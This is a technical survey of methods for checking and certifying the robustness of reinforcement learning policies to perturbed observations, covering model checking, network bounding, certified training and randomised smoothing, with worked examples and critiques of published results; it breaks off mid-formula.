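Gross and colleagues used deep Q-learning, which produces a deterministic policy, to train one policy for each of five environments: the taxi, a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, a grid with two moving obstacles, a power grid and a stock market. Each network had four layers of 512 neurons.

The measure of property impact was compared in Freeway with an earlier method, which simulates many episodes to estimate how much an attack on each feature lowers the reward. In Freeway the policy earns 1 for crossing the road and nothing otherwise, so the expected undiscounted reward equals the probability of crossing. The simulated estimates, from 300 samples per pixel, and the impacts computed by model checking gave similar maps. In both, the most influential pixels lay on the path of the chicken that the policy controls.

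The main experiment compares three methods at the same $\varepsilon$: the robustness check, which considers every reading of one named feature; a *property impact attack*, which applies FGSM to that feature; and ordinary FGSM on the whole observation. Each number is the change in the event's probability.

| Perturbed feature | $\varepsilon$ | Event | Exact check | Single-feature attack | FGSM on all features |
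|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: job-done flag | 1 | Endless trip with the second passenger | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi: job-done flag | 1 | Endless trip with no passenger | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi: fuel | 2 | Out of fuel with a passenger | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi: y-coordinate | 2 | Out of fuel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taxi: x-coordinate (two formulas) | 1 | Out of fuel before finishing a job | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
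| Obstacles: first obstacle's x-coordinate | 1 | Collision within 100 steps | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Power grid: non-renewable output | 1 | Blackout within 100 steps | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Stock market: selling price | 1 | Bankruptcy | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The paper uses the same label for running out of fuel with a passenger and running out without one. The order of the rows suggests that the fuel row refers to the first event and the y-coordinate row to the second.

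In the stock market case, errors of at most one unit in the selling price can raise the probability of bankruptcy by 0.81, but the two attacks raise it by at most 0.08. A tester who ran both attacks might therefore have wrongly passed the policy at $\alpha=0.1$.

FGSM attacks on the taxi's fuel reading had no impact, although the worst-case adversary can strand a passenger with certainty. Gross and colleagues explain that some properties require the policy to make correct decisions first. The taxi has to pick up a passenger before it can run out of fuel with them on board. FGSM pushes the policy away from its usual action at every step, which probably disrupts the pickup. The worst-case adversary can leave the readings alone until the passenger is in the taxi.

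In one case, the check found no impact. Under the conditions in the formula, no sequence of errors of size 1 in the job-done flag can make the taxi drive around forever without a passenger after its first job. However, errors in the same flag raise the probability of an endless trip *with* a passenger by 0.44.

The exact check took between 2 and 65 seconds per test on a laptop processor and was sometimes faster than the attack it outperformed. On the obstacle task, it took 65 seconds, while the single-feature attack took 213. According to Gross and colleagues, memory is the tighter limit. An attack fixes one action per state and produces a Markov chain, whereas the check has to store every action an adversary can cause.

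### Training against one attack

Gross and colleagues also tried to repair the taxi policy. The single-feature attack on the job-done flag had raised the probability of an endless trip with the second passenger from 0 to 0.19. After the original 60,000 training episodes, they trained the policy for another 5,000 episodes under this attack.

After retraining, the attack's impact through the job-done flag fell to 0, but its impact through every other feature became 1. If the retrained policy still never makes the endless trip when undisturbed, an attacker who can choose the feature can now cause the trip with certainty.

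Even the improvement is uncertain, because the reported 0 is the impact of the single-feature attack, which before retraining had found only 0.19 of the exact 0.44 impact through this flag. Running the exact check again would show whether retraining removed the weakness or only made FGSM miss it. The result is a reason to check every feature again after retraining, but the experiment covers one policy and one property, so it doesn't show that adversarial training usually does this much damage.

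### Two problems with the published table

Gross and colleagues describe the exact check's result as the impact of the optimal attack, but the attack is optimal only among those on the named feature. The check considers errors in that feature alone, while FGSM changes all of them, and FGSM did more harm in two rows. Its impact was 0.98 compared with the check's 0.95 for the power grid, and 0.87 compared with 0.86 for the obstacle task. At $\alpha=0.96$, the power grid policy would pass the check for non-renewable output, although an attack within the same $\varepsilon$ on all features exceeds the limit.

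Checking all features would have been feasible here. The power grid's state has five features, so at $\varepsilon=1$ each state has at most $3^5=243$ readings, 81 times as many as for one feature. The single-feature check took two seconds. If the time grew in proportion to the number of readings, the full check would take less than three minutes, plus the time needed for the additional states it reached.

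The second problem concerns the undisturbed probabilities. The paper prints 0.1 for a collision and 0.2 for a blackout, but these do not fit the other columns:

| Event | Printed $P$ | Printed $P^{max}$ | Difference | Printed impact | $P$ implied by the impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Blackout | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The blackout figures can't all be right. From a starting probability of 0.2, the largest possible increase is 0.8, but the paper reports impacts of 0.95 and 0.98. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point in both undisturbed probabilities. That would mean about one undisturbed run in a hundred has a collision within 100 steps, rather than one in ten. Gross and colleagues print the same values in the publisher's 2023 version, so this correction is an inference from the numbers. The correction makes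 little difference to the verdict, since both policies would fail any reasonable limit even with an impact of 0.77.

### Model sizes in 2026

COOL-MC and Storm are still in use, but the 2026 COOL-MC studies described here do not check every bounded perturbation. The sepsis policy's Markov chain had 717 states and 35,045 transitions. Gross removed input features from the network or shuffled their values to see which features mattered. The environments for the policies written by language models had up to 16,496 states, and Gross checked those policies only with correct observations.

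The bridge study comes closest to a robustness test. COOL-MC computed the probability that a bridge fails under the trained policy by building a Markov chain with 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. The full environment has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. With undisturbed observations, the probability that at least one bridge fails within the 20-year plan is 0.0355, though the environment's transition probabilities are partly artificial. Gross then changed the policy's observations in fixed ways and recomputed the probability.

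When the year given to the policy was always one of the last four in the plan, the probability of failure rose by about 0.04, to 0.0754. The policy had learned to do less maintenance near the end of the plan because failures after it ends don't count. The increase is the property impact of a single attack, in which some of the year readings are wrong by 16 years.

Another change rounded the first bridge's condition, rated from 0 to 9, to one of three values. The probability of failure fell only from 0.03547 to 0.03542. Gross concludes that a coarse rating of this bridge is sufficient, which is reasonable if inspectors always round this way. But the rounding is just one attack with $\varepsilon=2$, since it changes a rating by at most 2, and its small effect does not show that the policy can tolerate every error of up to 2 points. Such errors are realistic, since Gross cites evidence that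 different inspectors' ratings of the same component can differ by several points.

A full check of these errors looks feasible. With $\varepsilon=2$, each bridge has at most five possible readings, so the three together have at most 125 combinations. The check would run the policy at most 19.6 million times over all 156,579 states. COOL-MC processed the 27,856 states of the undisturbed chain in 51 seconds. At the same speed per run, the check would take about ten hours.

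## Bounding the policy network when perturbations cannot be listed

A bridge rating that may be off by two points has at most five possible readings, but a robot's joint angle that may be off by 0.05 has infinitely many, so no program can run the policy on each one. Images have too many possible versions to test individually, even when pixels take whole-number values. If each pixel in an 84 × 84 greyscale image can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, there are $3^{7056}$ possible images, a number with 3,367 digits. To check every case, a tester has to work out which outputs the network can produce over the whole ball of perturbed inputs at once.

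*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the basic problem as deciding whether any input in a set $\mathcal X$ makes a network $f$ produce an output in a set $\mathcal Y$ of unsafe outputs. In the survey's example, a robot with a laser range sensor has an obstacle straight ahead. The set $\mathcal X$ contains every sensor reading within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, and $\mathcal Y$ contains the outputs in which "forward" has the highest score. If no input in $\mathcal X$ gives such an output, no allowed perturbation can make the robot drive forward in that state.

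### Exact solving

Most policy networks that researchers verify use *ReLU* neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs, then outputs $h=\max(0,z)$. This function is linear on either side of zero, so the network is linear over any set of inputs for which no neuron's $z$ changes sign.

A *mixed-integer program* represents the sign with a variable $b$ that is either 0 or 1. If $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the constraints are

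$$h\ge 0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le u\,b,\quad h\le z-l(1-b).$$

With $b=0$ the constraints force $h$ to be 0, and with $b=1$ they force $h$ to equal $z$. The solver then finds the highest or lowest output over $\mathcal X$. *Satisfiability* solvers instead search for an input that satisfies both the network's equations and the condition for an unsafe output. They either return such an input or prove that none exists.

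These methods are sound and *complete*, meaning that with enough time they always return an answer. But the problem is NP-hard, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A neuron is *unstable* if its $z$ can have either sign over $\mathcal X$, and each unstable neuron doubles the number of possible sign patterns. In the networks that Gross and colleagues checked, 100 unstable neurons would give about $10^{30}$ patterns. Solvers can rule out most patterns without trying them, but sometimes too many remain.

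### Passing intervals through a network

Bounding methods avoid this search by computing a range that is certain to contain every possible output. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, give a small example with two inputs. The true observation is $(0,1)$ and $\varepsilon=2$, so $x_1$ lies in $[-2,2]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1,3]$. The first layer computes

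$$z_1=2x_1+x_2,\qquad z_2=-3x_1+4x_2.$$

*Interval propagation* bounds each sum by adding the extreme values of its terms. This gives $z_1$ a range from $-4-1=-5$ to $4+3=7$. In $z_2$, the first weight is negative, so the first term is highest when its input is lowest, and $z_2$ ranges from $-6-4=-10$ to $6+12=18$. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, which leaves $h_1$ in $[0,7]$ and $h_2$ in $[0,18]$.

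The second layer applies ReLU to $4h_1-2h_2$ and $2h_1+h_2$, and the network's output is the second result minus twice the first. The same arithmetic bounds the output between −56 and 32. An exact solver finds that the true range is −33 to about 18.9.

The computed range is wide because interval propagation ignores that neurons share inputs. To reach −56, the network would need $h_1=7$ and $h_2=0$ at the same time. But $h_1$ is 7 only at the corner $(2,3)$, where $h_2$ is 6.

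### Linear relaxation and branching

*Linear relaxation* keeps track of some of these dependencies. For an unstable neuron, it encloses the ReLU function between two straight lines:

$$\lambda z\ \le\ h\ \le\ \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

For $h_1$, the upper line is $0.583z_1+2.92$. It is exact at both ends of the range and too high in between. The program replaces every unstable neuron with one of its lines and works backwards from the output until only the original inputs remain. In the example, this gives

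$$\text{output}\ \ge\ -1.75x_1-0.875x_2-35.9.$$

A linear function is easy to minimise over a box. The minimum here is −42, at the corner $(2,3)$, and the corresponding upper bound is 24.3.

| Method | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −56 | 32 |
| Linear relaxation | −42 | 24.3 |
| Exact solving | −33 | 18.9 |

Suppose the policy changes its action if the output exceeds 28. Linear relaxation proves that this can't happen, but interval propagation does not. *Branch and bound* splits the set and bounds each piece separately. If we cut the box at $x_1=0$ and repeat the interval calculation, the upper bound is 24 in the left half and 26 in the right, so one split is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 28. A threshold of 20 would require more splits or tighter bounds. Many tools split on the sign of an unstable neuron instead of cutting the box.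 In the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially, which no complete method can avoid unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

Computing the bounds takes little time. According to Zhang and colleagues, interval propagation adds about twice the computation of running the network once, and the combination of intervals and linear relaxation they used in 2020 is only a few times slower than an ordinary run. The most precise relaxations can be orders of magnitude slower.

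If the computed range contains no unsafe output, the decision is safe. If it contains only unsafe outputs, a violation is certain. If it contains both safe and unsafe outputs, the result is inconclusive. For bounding methods, the survey by Marzari and colleagues defines a violation as a range containing only unsafe outputs. A policy that does not meet that definition may still be unsafe, so a robustness guarantee requires a range with no unsafe outputs.

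The 2025 method by Marzari and colleagues tightens the bounds by estimating each neuron's range from random inputs. This helps on problems that other verifiers cannot finish, but the estimated ranges may miss a small share of the ball. An adversary can choose an input from that share, so a verdict of "robust" is not strictly sound.

### From action values to possible actions

A deep Q-network predicts a value for each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. Suppose the bounds over one state's perturbation set are as follows:

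| Action | Lower bound | Upper bound | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 4.1 | 5.0 | yes |
| $b$ | 3.2 | 4.3 | yes |
| $c$ | 1 | 2 | no |

Action $a$ is always worth at least 4.1 and $c$ is never worth more than 2, so no allowed observation makes the policy choose $c$. The ranges for $a$ and $b$ overlap, so neither can be ruled out. The set $\{a,b\}$ is a *superset* of the permissive policy's $\Omega(s)$ because it contains every action an adversary can cause and possibly some that the adversary cannot.

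Here $b$ may be such an extra action. We cannot tell from the ranges whether $b$ can reach 4.3 at an observation where $a$ has value 4.1. If the two values rise and fall together, $a$ may always have the higher value. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound the difference $Q(\hat s,b)-Q(\hat s,a)$ directly. If its upper bound is −0.1, the bounds certify that the policy always chooses $a$.

A tester with a finite model of the environment can replace $\Omega(s)$ with these supersets and use a model checker to compute $P^{max}(\varphi)$ and $P^{min}(\varphi)$ as before. As with a free choice among a stochastic policy's actions, the extra options can make the computed worst case more severe than the true one, but never less, so a verdict of "robust" is sound.

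A policy may fail the check even when its true probability of reaching the hazard is below the threshold $\alpha$. For example, the corridor policy that always goes right reaches the hazard with probability 0.011 whatever it observes. If loose bounds fail to exclude "left" at position 2, the model checker returns 0.474 and the policy fails at $\alpha=0.05$, even though no observation can make it turn left.

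Attacks help narrow down such cases because the damage they do is a lower limit on the largest property impact, while the model with supersets gives an upper limit. If $\alpha$ lies between the two, the tester can use an exact solver to check whether some allowed observation causes each action in the model's worst attack. Removing the impossible actions and rerunning the model checker lowers the upper limit.

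Bounds can also guide a policy while it runs. *CARRL*, a method by Lütjens, Everett and How, takes an existing deep Q-network and chooses the action whose value has the highest lower bound. Suppose the network values $a$ at 4.6 and $b$ at 4.2 for the received observation, but over all true states consistent with that observation, the lower bounds are 3.0 for $a$ and 3.9 for $b$. An ordinary policy would choose $a$, whereas CARRL would choose $b$. CARRL guards against an error in the current observation but still relies on the network's predictions, so if the network overestimates $b$ everywhere, the lower bound for $b$ is too high as well.

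### Certified actions in Atari games

Zhang and colleagues tested certification on four Atari games in 2020. They trained deep Q-networks with a penalty that grows when another action's Q-value approaches or exceeds that of the preferred action anywhere in the perturbation set. Finding the worst point in the set exactly would take too long, so one version estimated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), and another computed an upper bound on the penalty using convex relaxation, the family of methods that includes linear relaxation.

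They then measured the *action certification rate*, the share of actions during play that provably stay the same under every perturbation within $\varepsilon$. The table gives averages over 50 episodes at $\varepsilon=1/255$, with scores under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Game | PGD training: score under attack | PGD training: actions certified | Convex relaxation: score under attack | Convex relaxation: actions certified |
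|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 0% | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 23.7 | 0% | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,006.0 | 0% | 1,232.4 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 20,402 | 0% | 44,732 | 47.5% |

On Pong, both agents kept a perfect score under attack, but the bounds certified every action of one agent and none of the PGD-trained agent's. An action is uncertified when the bounding method could not prove that every allowed perturbation leaves it unchanged. For each of the PGD-trained agent's actions, there may be a perturbation that changes it, which PGD failed to find, or there may be none and the bounds may be too loose to prove it.

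A perturbation that changes an uncertified action does not necessarily lower the score. On RoadRunner, 52.5% of the convex-relaxation agent's actions were uncertified, yet the agent scored about as much under this one attack method as without an attack (44,638).

The certification rate also depends on how tightly the bounding method can bound the network. Convex-relaxation training favours networks with tight bounds, so it can raise the certification rate partly by making the network easier to analyse. We therefore can't rank two policies by robustness from their certification rates alone.

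A certificate also covers only perturbations up to its $\varepsilon$. In later tests by Nie and colleagues, a convex-relaxation agent for Pong had 100% of its actions certified at 1/255 and still scored 21.0 under attack at 3/255, but its score fell to −19.75 at 5/255. An agent trained with A3C, an ordinary method, had no certified actions but scored slightly higher at 5/255, at −17.85.

### Networks whose outputs cannot change quickly

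Another approach uses a network that is *1-Lipschitz* in the $\ell_\infty$ norm by construction, which means that changing its input by at most $\varepsilon$ changes each output by at most $\varepsilon$. If the outputs are a policy's action scores, such a perturbation can lower the best score by at most $\varepsilon$ and raise the second-best by at most $\varepsilon$, so the action cannot change if the gap between them is more than $2\varepsilon$. With scores of 0.62 and 0.50, for example, the policy keeps its action for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.06.

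In their method, SortRL, Nie and colleagues use neurons of the form

$$x_{\text{new}}=\sum_i (1-\rho)\rho^{\,i-1}\,\big[\text{$i$-th largest entry of } |x+b|\big],\qquad 0\le\rho<1.$$

Adding the constant $b$, taking absolute values and sorting never increase the largest difference between two inputs. The weighted sum doesn't increase it either, because the weights add up to at most 1. The same is true of a stack of these layers, so one ordinary run of the network gives the certificate.

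Training this kind of network directly by reinforcement learning was difficult, so Nie and colleagues trained it to imitate an ordinary policy. For the video games, they used 100,000 recorded states and actions and added a loss term that widens the gap between the two highest action scores. On RoadRunner, 99.98% of actions were certified against perturbations of up to 1/255. Under a PGD attack at 5/255, the policy scored 40,905, while the best earlier method they tested scored 31,545.

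The restriction can slightly reduce performance. SortRL did slightly worse than the policies it imitated on the undisturbed versions of two simple control tasks, MountainCar and LunarLander. Its certificate can also underestimate the policy's robustness, because the score gap gives only a lower limit on the distance to the nearest observation that changes the action.

### From single decisions to whole episodes

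Each of these certificates covers a single decision. Marzari and colleagues call this *step-wise* verification and distinguish it from *multi-step* verification, which covers what happens as the policy and environment interact.

If step-wise certificates cover every decision in an episode, no attack can change that episode. Now imagine running the policy twice with the same random outcomes, once with an attack and once without. The two runs can differ only after an uncertified decision. For every allowed attack $\delta$ and every property $\varphi$ of an episode, therefore,

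$$|P_\delta(\varphi)-P(\varphi)|\ \le\ \Pr(\text{an undisturbed episode contains an uncertified decision}).$$

The right-hand side is an upper limit on the smallest $\alpha$ for which the policy is $(\varepsilon,\alpha)$-robust. In the 2020 Pong test, the bounds certified every decision in all 50 episodes. If those episodes were independent and started from typical conditions, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of episodes contain an uncertified decision, and therefore that no attack within 1/255 changes the probability of any such property by more than 0.06. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the reward is certain for the starts they tested, because they could not check every possible one.

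The same reasoning may not give a useful bound for BankHeist, despite its 98.4% certification rate. At that rate, an episode of 1,000 decisions would have 16 uncertified decisions on average. If these were spread evenly across episodes, nearly every episode would contain at least one and the bound would be close to 1, but it would be much tighter if they all fell in a few episodes. Reporting the share of fully certified episodes alongside the share of certified actions would settle this.

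To do better, a tester has to follow what happens after each uncertified decision. With $n$ such decisions and $m$ possible actions at each, there are up to $m^n$ action sequences. (Zhang and colleagues mistakenly print $n^m$.) With 16 decisions and two possible actions at each, there are up to 65,536 sequences. The true number may be higher, because a different action can lead to new states with more uncertified decisions.

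When a robot's actions are continuous, almost any perturbation changes its motor commands slightly, so a certificate can at most limit the size of the change. How much that change matters depends on the environment. Zhang and colleagues left the step from bounded actions to bounded reward for future work.

### Following sets of states through time

*Reachability analysis* tracks a set of possible states instead of a single run. Marzari and colleagues cite the 2021 work by Everett and colleagues on *neural feedback loops* as a representative method. In these loops, a network controls a system and receives the resulting state as its next input. The program starts with a set of initial states and bounds the actions the network can return for them. It then uses the equations of motion to bound the next states, and repeats the process. To include observation errors, the tester enlarges the set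 by $\varepsilon$ before bounding the actions. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, no run can reach one within the number of steps analyzed.

The bounds can grow quickly. For example, a robot might start between 0.9 and 1.1 metres from a target and, at each step, move towards it by half the measured distance, where the measurement may be off by up to 0.1 metres. An interval calculation bounds the movement and the position separately, so it includes cases where the robot is at the near end of its range but makes the movement it would make from the far end.

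| Step | True range of distances | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.35 | −0.10 to 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.025 to 0.225 | −0.45 to 0.70 |

If there is a wall 0.3 metres beyond the target, the interval bound raises a false alarm at step 3, even though the real robot never overshoots by more than 0.1 metres. Linear bounds avoid the problem here because they express the movement in terms of the position, and Everett and colleagues use them partly for this reason. With a real network, these bounds are only approximate, so the error still accumulates over time, and splitting the sets to reduce it takes more computation.

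This kind of reachability analysis can show whether a collision is possible, but not how likely it is. Bacci and Parker's verification of probabilistic deep policies addresses likelihood by dividing a continuous state space into regions and bounding the probability of each action over each region. Suppose a policy brakes with a probability between 0.90 and 0.97 throughout one region, and failing to brake causes a collision half the time. The probability of a collision on that step is then between 0.015 and 0.05. A model checker can combine such ranges into an upper bound on the probability of failure within a given number of steps.

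This suits stochastic policies much better than letting an adversary choose any action with positive probability. Enlarging each region by $\varepsilon$ before bounding the network would extend the method to false observations and give a sound bound on $P^{max}(\varphi)$. But the number of regions rises steeply with the number of state features, and wide regions give loose bounds.

Some systems add a *shield*, a separate check that replaces unsafe actions while the system runs. A related tool from control theory, the *barrier function*, assigns each state a number, and the system stays safe as long as that number stays above zero. These methods can give guarantees over long periods, but only for the model and state information they use. If the shield receives the same false GPS position as the policy, it may allow a turn into a wall.

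### Current tools and their limits

Software for step-wise checks is fairly mature. Marzari and colleagues compare verifiers on fully connected ReLU policies with discrete actions, for tasks such as CartPole, LunarLander and aircraft control. Exact solvers and bounding tools performed similarly on a standard aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. On the reinforcement learning tasks, bounding tools scaled better as the number of checks grew. The survey singles out α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, which combine linear relaxation with branch and bound. (The α in the first name has nothing to do with the limit on a property's change.)

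Other tools look for *all* the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. This is harder still, but it shows engineers where a policy needs more training. On VCAS, another collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method called PREMAP found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds without including any safe inputs. On LunarLander, PREMAP found 75.1% in 85 seconds. The remaining quarter may contain the observation an adversary would use, so an approximation like this can help engineers repair a policy but cannot certify it.

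Multi-step tools are much less developed. The survey's main table lists more than a dozen step-wise methods and three multi-step ones, all three marked as checking safety but none as checking robustness. No standard benchmarks exist for comparing them. Most methods also assume that the environment's dynamics are known or closely approximated, but a real robot may have worn tyres or carry an unexpected load.

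Newer policy architectures are harder to bound. For a recurrent policy, such as an LSTM, a verifier also has to bound the memory states that real histories can produce. Simple interval bounds include states that no history could produce, which leads to false alarms. Transformers use attention and softmax, which are not piecewise linear, so exact methods for ReLU networks do not carry over directly.

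## Statistical guarantees from adding random noise

A tester can avoid bounding the network altogether by adding random noise to its observations. This method, *randomised smoothing*, began as a defence for image classifiers. It only requires running the policy many times, so it works equally well for a small network, an LSTM or a transformer. At each step, the system adds noise to the observation $\hat s$ it receives and passes the result to the policy:

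$$\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)=\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s+\Delta),\qquad \Delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Each feature gets its own normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the guarantee covers the resulting noisy policy $\tilde\pi$. In this section, $\varepsilon$ is the total $\ell_2$ size of all perturbations in an episode, and $\varepsilon_{\text{step}}$ is a limit per step.

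### The Gaussian bound

Suppose a car makes a single decision from a distance reading of 5 plus Gaussian noise with $\sigma=1$. The policy crashes the car if the noisy reading is above 6.645, which happens with probability 0.05. An adversary who raises the reading by 0.5 increases this probability to 0.126, because noise above 1.145 is now enough to cause a crash. Raising the reading by 1 increases it to 0.26.

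This example is as bad as it gets. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if an event has probability $p$ under noise alone, then under any attack of total size $\varepsilon$

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\varepsilon/\sigma\big)\ \le\ P_\delta(\varphi)\ \le\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\varepsilon/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Their Theorem 1 gives the lower limit. The upper limit, which they also state, follows by applying the theorem to the event *not* happening. The event can be anything that the record of a finite episode settles, such as a collision within 100 steps.

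| Probability under noise alone | Upper limit, $\varepsilon/\sigma=0.5$ | Upper limit, $\varepsilon/\sigma=1$ | Upper limit, $\varepsilon/\sigma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.138 |
| 0.05 | 0.126 | 0.260 | 0.639 |
| 0.40 | 0.597 | 0.772 | 0.960 |

For an event with probability 0.05, limiting the increase to $\alpha=0.1$ allows a probability of at most 0.15 under attack. The bound proves that this limit is met for $\varepsilon/\sigma$ up to about 0.61, which includes 0.5 but not 1. A policy may still meet the limit at 1, since few policies are as fragile as the one in the car example.

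For a single decision, the bound follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart. The attack shifts the bell curve of noisy readings, which makes readings on one side more likely and those on the other less likely. Among all sets of readings with probability 0.05 before the shift, the far tail in the direction of the shift gains the most probability, and this is exactly the set on which the car crashes.

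### An adversary that adapts during the episode

Over several steps, an adversary can infer something about the earlier noise from the policy's actions. It might wait until the noise has pushed the car towards a wall and only then use its budget. The later perturbations then depend on the earlier noise, so the noisy observations of the whole episode no longer follow a single shifted bell curve, and the proof for image classifiers doesn't apply.

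Kumar and colleagues fill this gap by simplifying the adversary in stages, without ever making the worst case milder:

1. If the adversary chooses at random, replace each random choice with the most damaging one.
2. If it leaves some of its budget unused, let it spend the rest at the last step.
3. Take the last two steps it perturbs. Given everything that happened before them, the worst case depends only on the combined length of the two perturbations, so move all the remaining budget to the earlier step.
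4. Repeat until the whole budget falls on one feature of the first observation.

The statistical guarantee from adding Gaussian noise holds because the noise is spread equally in every direction and the system draws it after the adversary has chosen its perturbation. The guarantee does not cover an adversary that could predict the noise, for instance by guessing the random seed.

Kumar and colleagues prove that no adaptive attack on any policy can beat the worst case, over all possible games, of simply attacking the first observation. They point out that this does not imply that attacking the first observation is the best strategy against a real policy.

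### What happens to a per-step limit

Over $H$ steps, a per-step limit of $\varepsilon_{\text{step}}$ allows a total of $\varepsilon_{\text{step}}\sqrt H$. If $\varepsilon_{\text{step}}$ is $0.05\sigma$, the total is $0.5\sigma$ after 100 steps, $\sigma$ after 400 and $2\sigma$ after 1,600. The upper limit for an event with probability 0.05 therefore rises from 0.126 to 0.260 and then 0.639, even though the per-step limit stays the same.

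The conversion is much worse for images. A change of 1/255 in every pixel of an 84 × 84 image has an $\ell_2$ size of $84/255=0.33$, and the total over 250 such images is 5.2. Even if the noise were as large as the whole brightness range ($\sigma=1$), the upper limit for the same event would be 0.9998. Bounds on the network suit this kind of attack far better. For example, Zhang and colleagues used them to certify every action of a Freeway policy at 1/255.

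The method can also fail to give useful guarantees for long games, for a related reason. Kumar and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for a version of Pong that ends after one point, but not for the full game to 21. The bound has to hold even for games in which one perturbation ruins every later reward, but in Pong each point is only loosely connected to the last, so a real adversary would have to attack the points one by one.

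### Guaranteed rewards and rewards under attack

Kumar and colleagues bound the average reward by applying the formula to the event that the total reward exceeds $x$, for each threshold $x$, and adding up the results. They tested this on one-point Pong, a 250-step version of Freeway, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Mountain Car (driving an underpowered car up a hill), using 10,000 noisy episodes for each guarantee. Their Atari games sometimes repeat an action at random. Otherwise, a policy could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations.

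The paper also introduces an attack that saves its budget for steps where the policy's Q-network predicts that a wrong action would greatly reduce the return. On Pong and CartPole, ordinary policies scored lower under this attack than the noisy policies were guaranteed to score under *any* attack of the same size. This is a success for the method, although the comparison also reflects a difference in training, since only the noisy policies were trained with noise.

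The noisy policies did much better under attack than their guarantees required. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantees were loose or the attack was weak. An attacker can estimate the average effect of a perturbation over many noise samples, but the policy acts on one sample that the attacker doesn't know.

### Certifying actions as well as rewards

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use noise in two different ways. To certify single actions, they average the Q-network's values over many noisy copies of the observation and choose the action with the highest average. If the network's values lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, the action cannot change under any perturbation of $\ell_2$ size up to

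$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{Q_1-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{Q_2-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right],$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the two highest averages. With averages of 7 and 4, a range of 0 to 10 and $\sigma=0.1$, the radius is 0.039. If the range were −10 to 10, it would be only 0.026. CROP therefore estimates the range from a sample of states and clips the network's values to fit it. More noise increases the factor $\sigma$ but also tends to bring the two averages closer together, so the best $\sigma$ depends on the game.

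For a deterministic game, CROP turns these radii into a guarantee on total reward by searching a tree. At each state it follows every action that, according to the radii, an attack of size $\varepsilon_{\text{step}}$ could cause, and takes the lowest total reward of any branch as the guarantee. It then raises $\varepsilon_{\text{step}}$ to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and extends the tree.

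For other games, CROP adds one noise sample per step, as Kumar and colleagues do, and bounds either the mean reward or a percentile. The bound on the mean subtracts

$$\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\ \varepsilon_{\text{step}}\sqrt H$$

from the average reward under noise. In a game with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, a noisy policy that wins 95% of the time is guaranteed only 55% when $\varepsilon_{\text{step}}\sqrt H=0.5\sigma$. The Gaussian bound guarantees 87%.

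The percentile bound is tighter. At the same budget, the median reward under attack is at least the 31st percentile of the rewards under noise alone. But a policy that crashes in 40% of episodes may still have an excellent median reward. In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) object that CROP covers only adversaries that do not adapt. The proof by Kumar and colleagues removes this objection for the percentile bound, since the two formulas agree when $\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{step}}\sqrt H$.

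Wu and colleagues certified policies from nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a highway-driving task, and also attacked them with PGD. No attacked reward fell below its guarantee. The guarantee from the tree search often equalled the attacked reward, so the worst-case reward is known exactly at those values of $\varepsilon_{\text{step}}$. On Freeway, the guarantees for the most robust policies stayed close to the attacked rewards even for large perturbations. On Pong, the tree search gave non-zero guarantees only for small perturbations and little noise. As with Zhang and colleagues' two Pong agents, some policies earned the same reward under PGD but had very different guarantees.

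### Bounding the whole reward distribution at once

An attack changes how often each kind of episode occurs. *ReCePS* limits this change with an *$f$-divergence*, a family of measures of the distance between distributions, and looks for the allowed change that gives the lowest average reward. If $J$ is the reward of a noisy episode and $d$ is the largest divergence an attack can cause, then the average reward under attack is at least

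$$v\Big[u-\mathbb E\,f^*\big(u+d-J/v\big)\Big],\qquad f^*(x)=\max_{y>0}\,\big(xy-f(y)\big),$$

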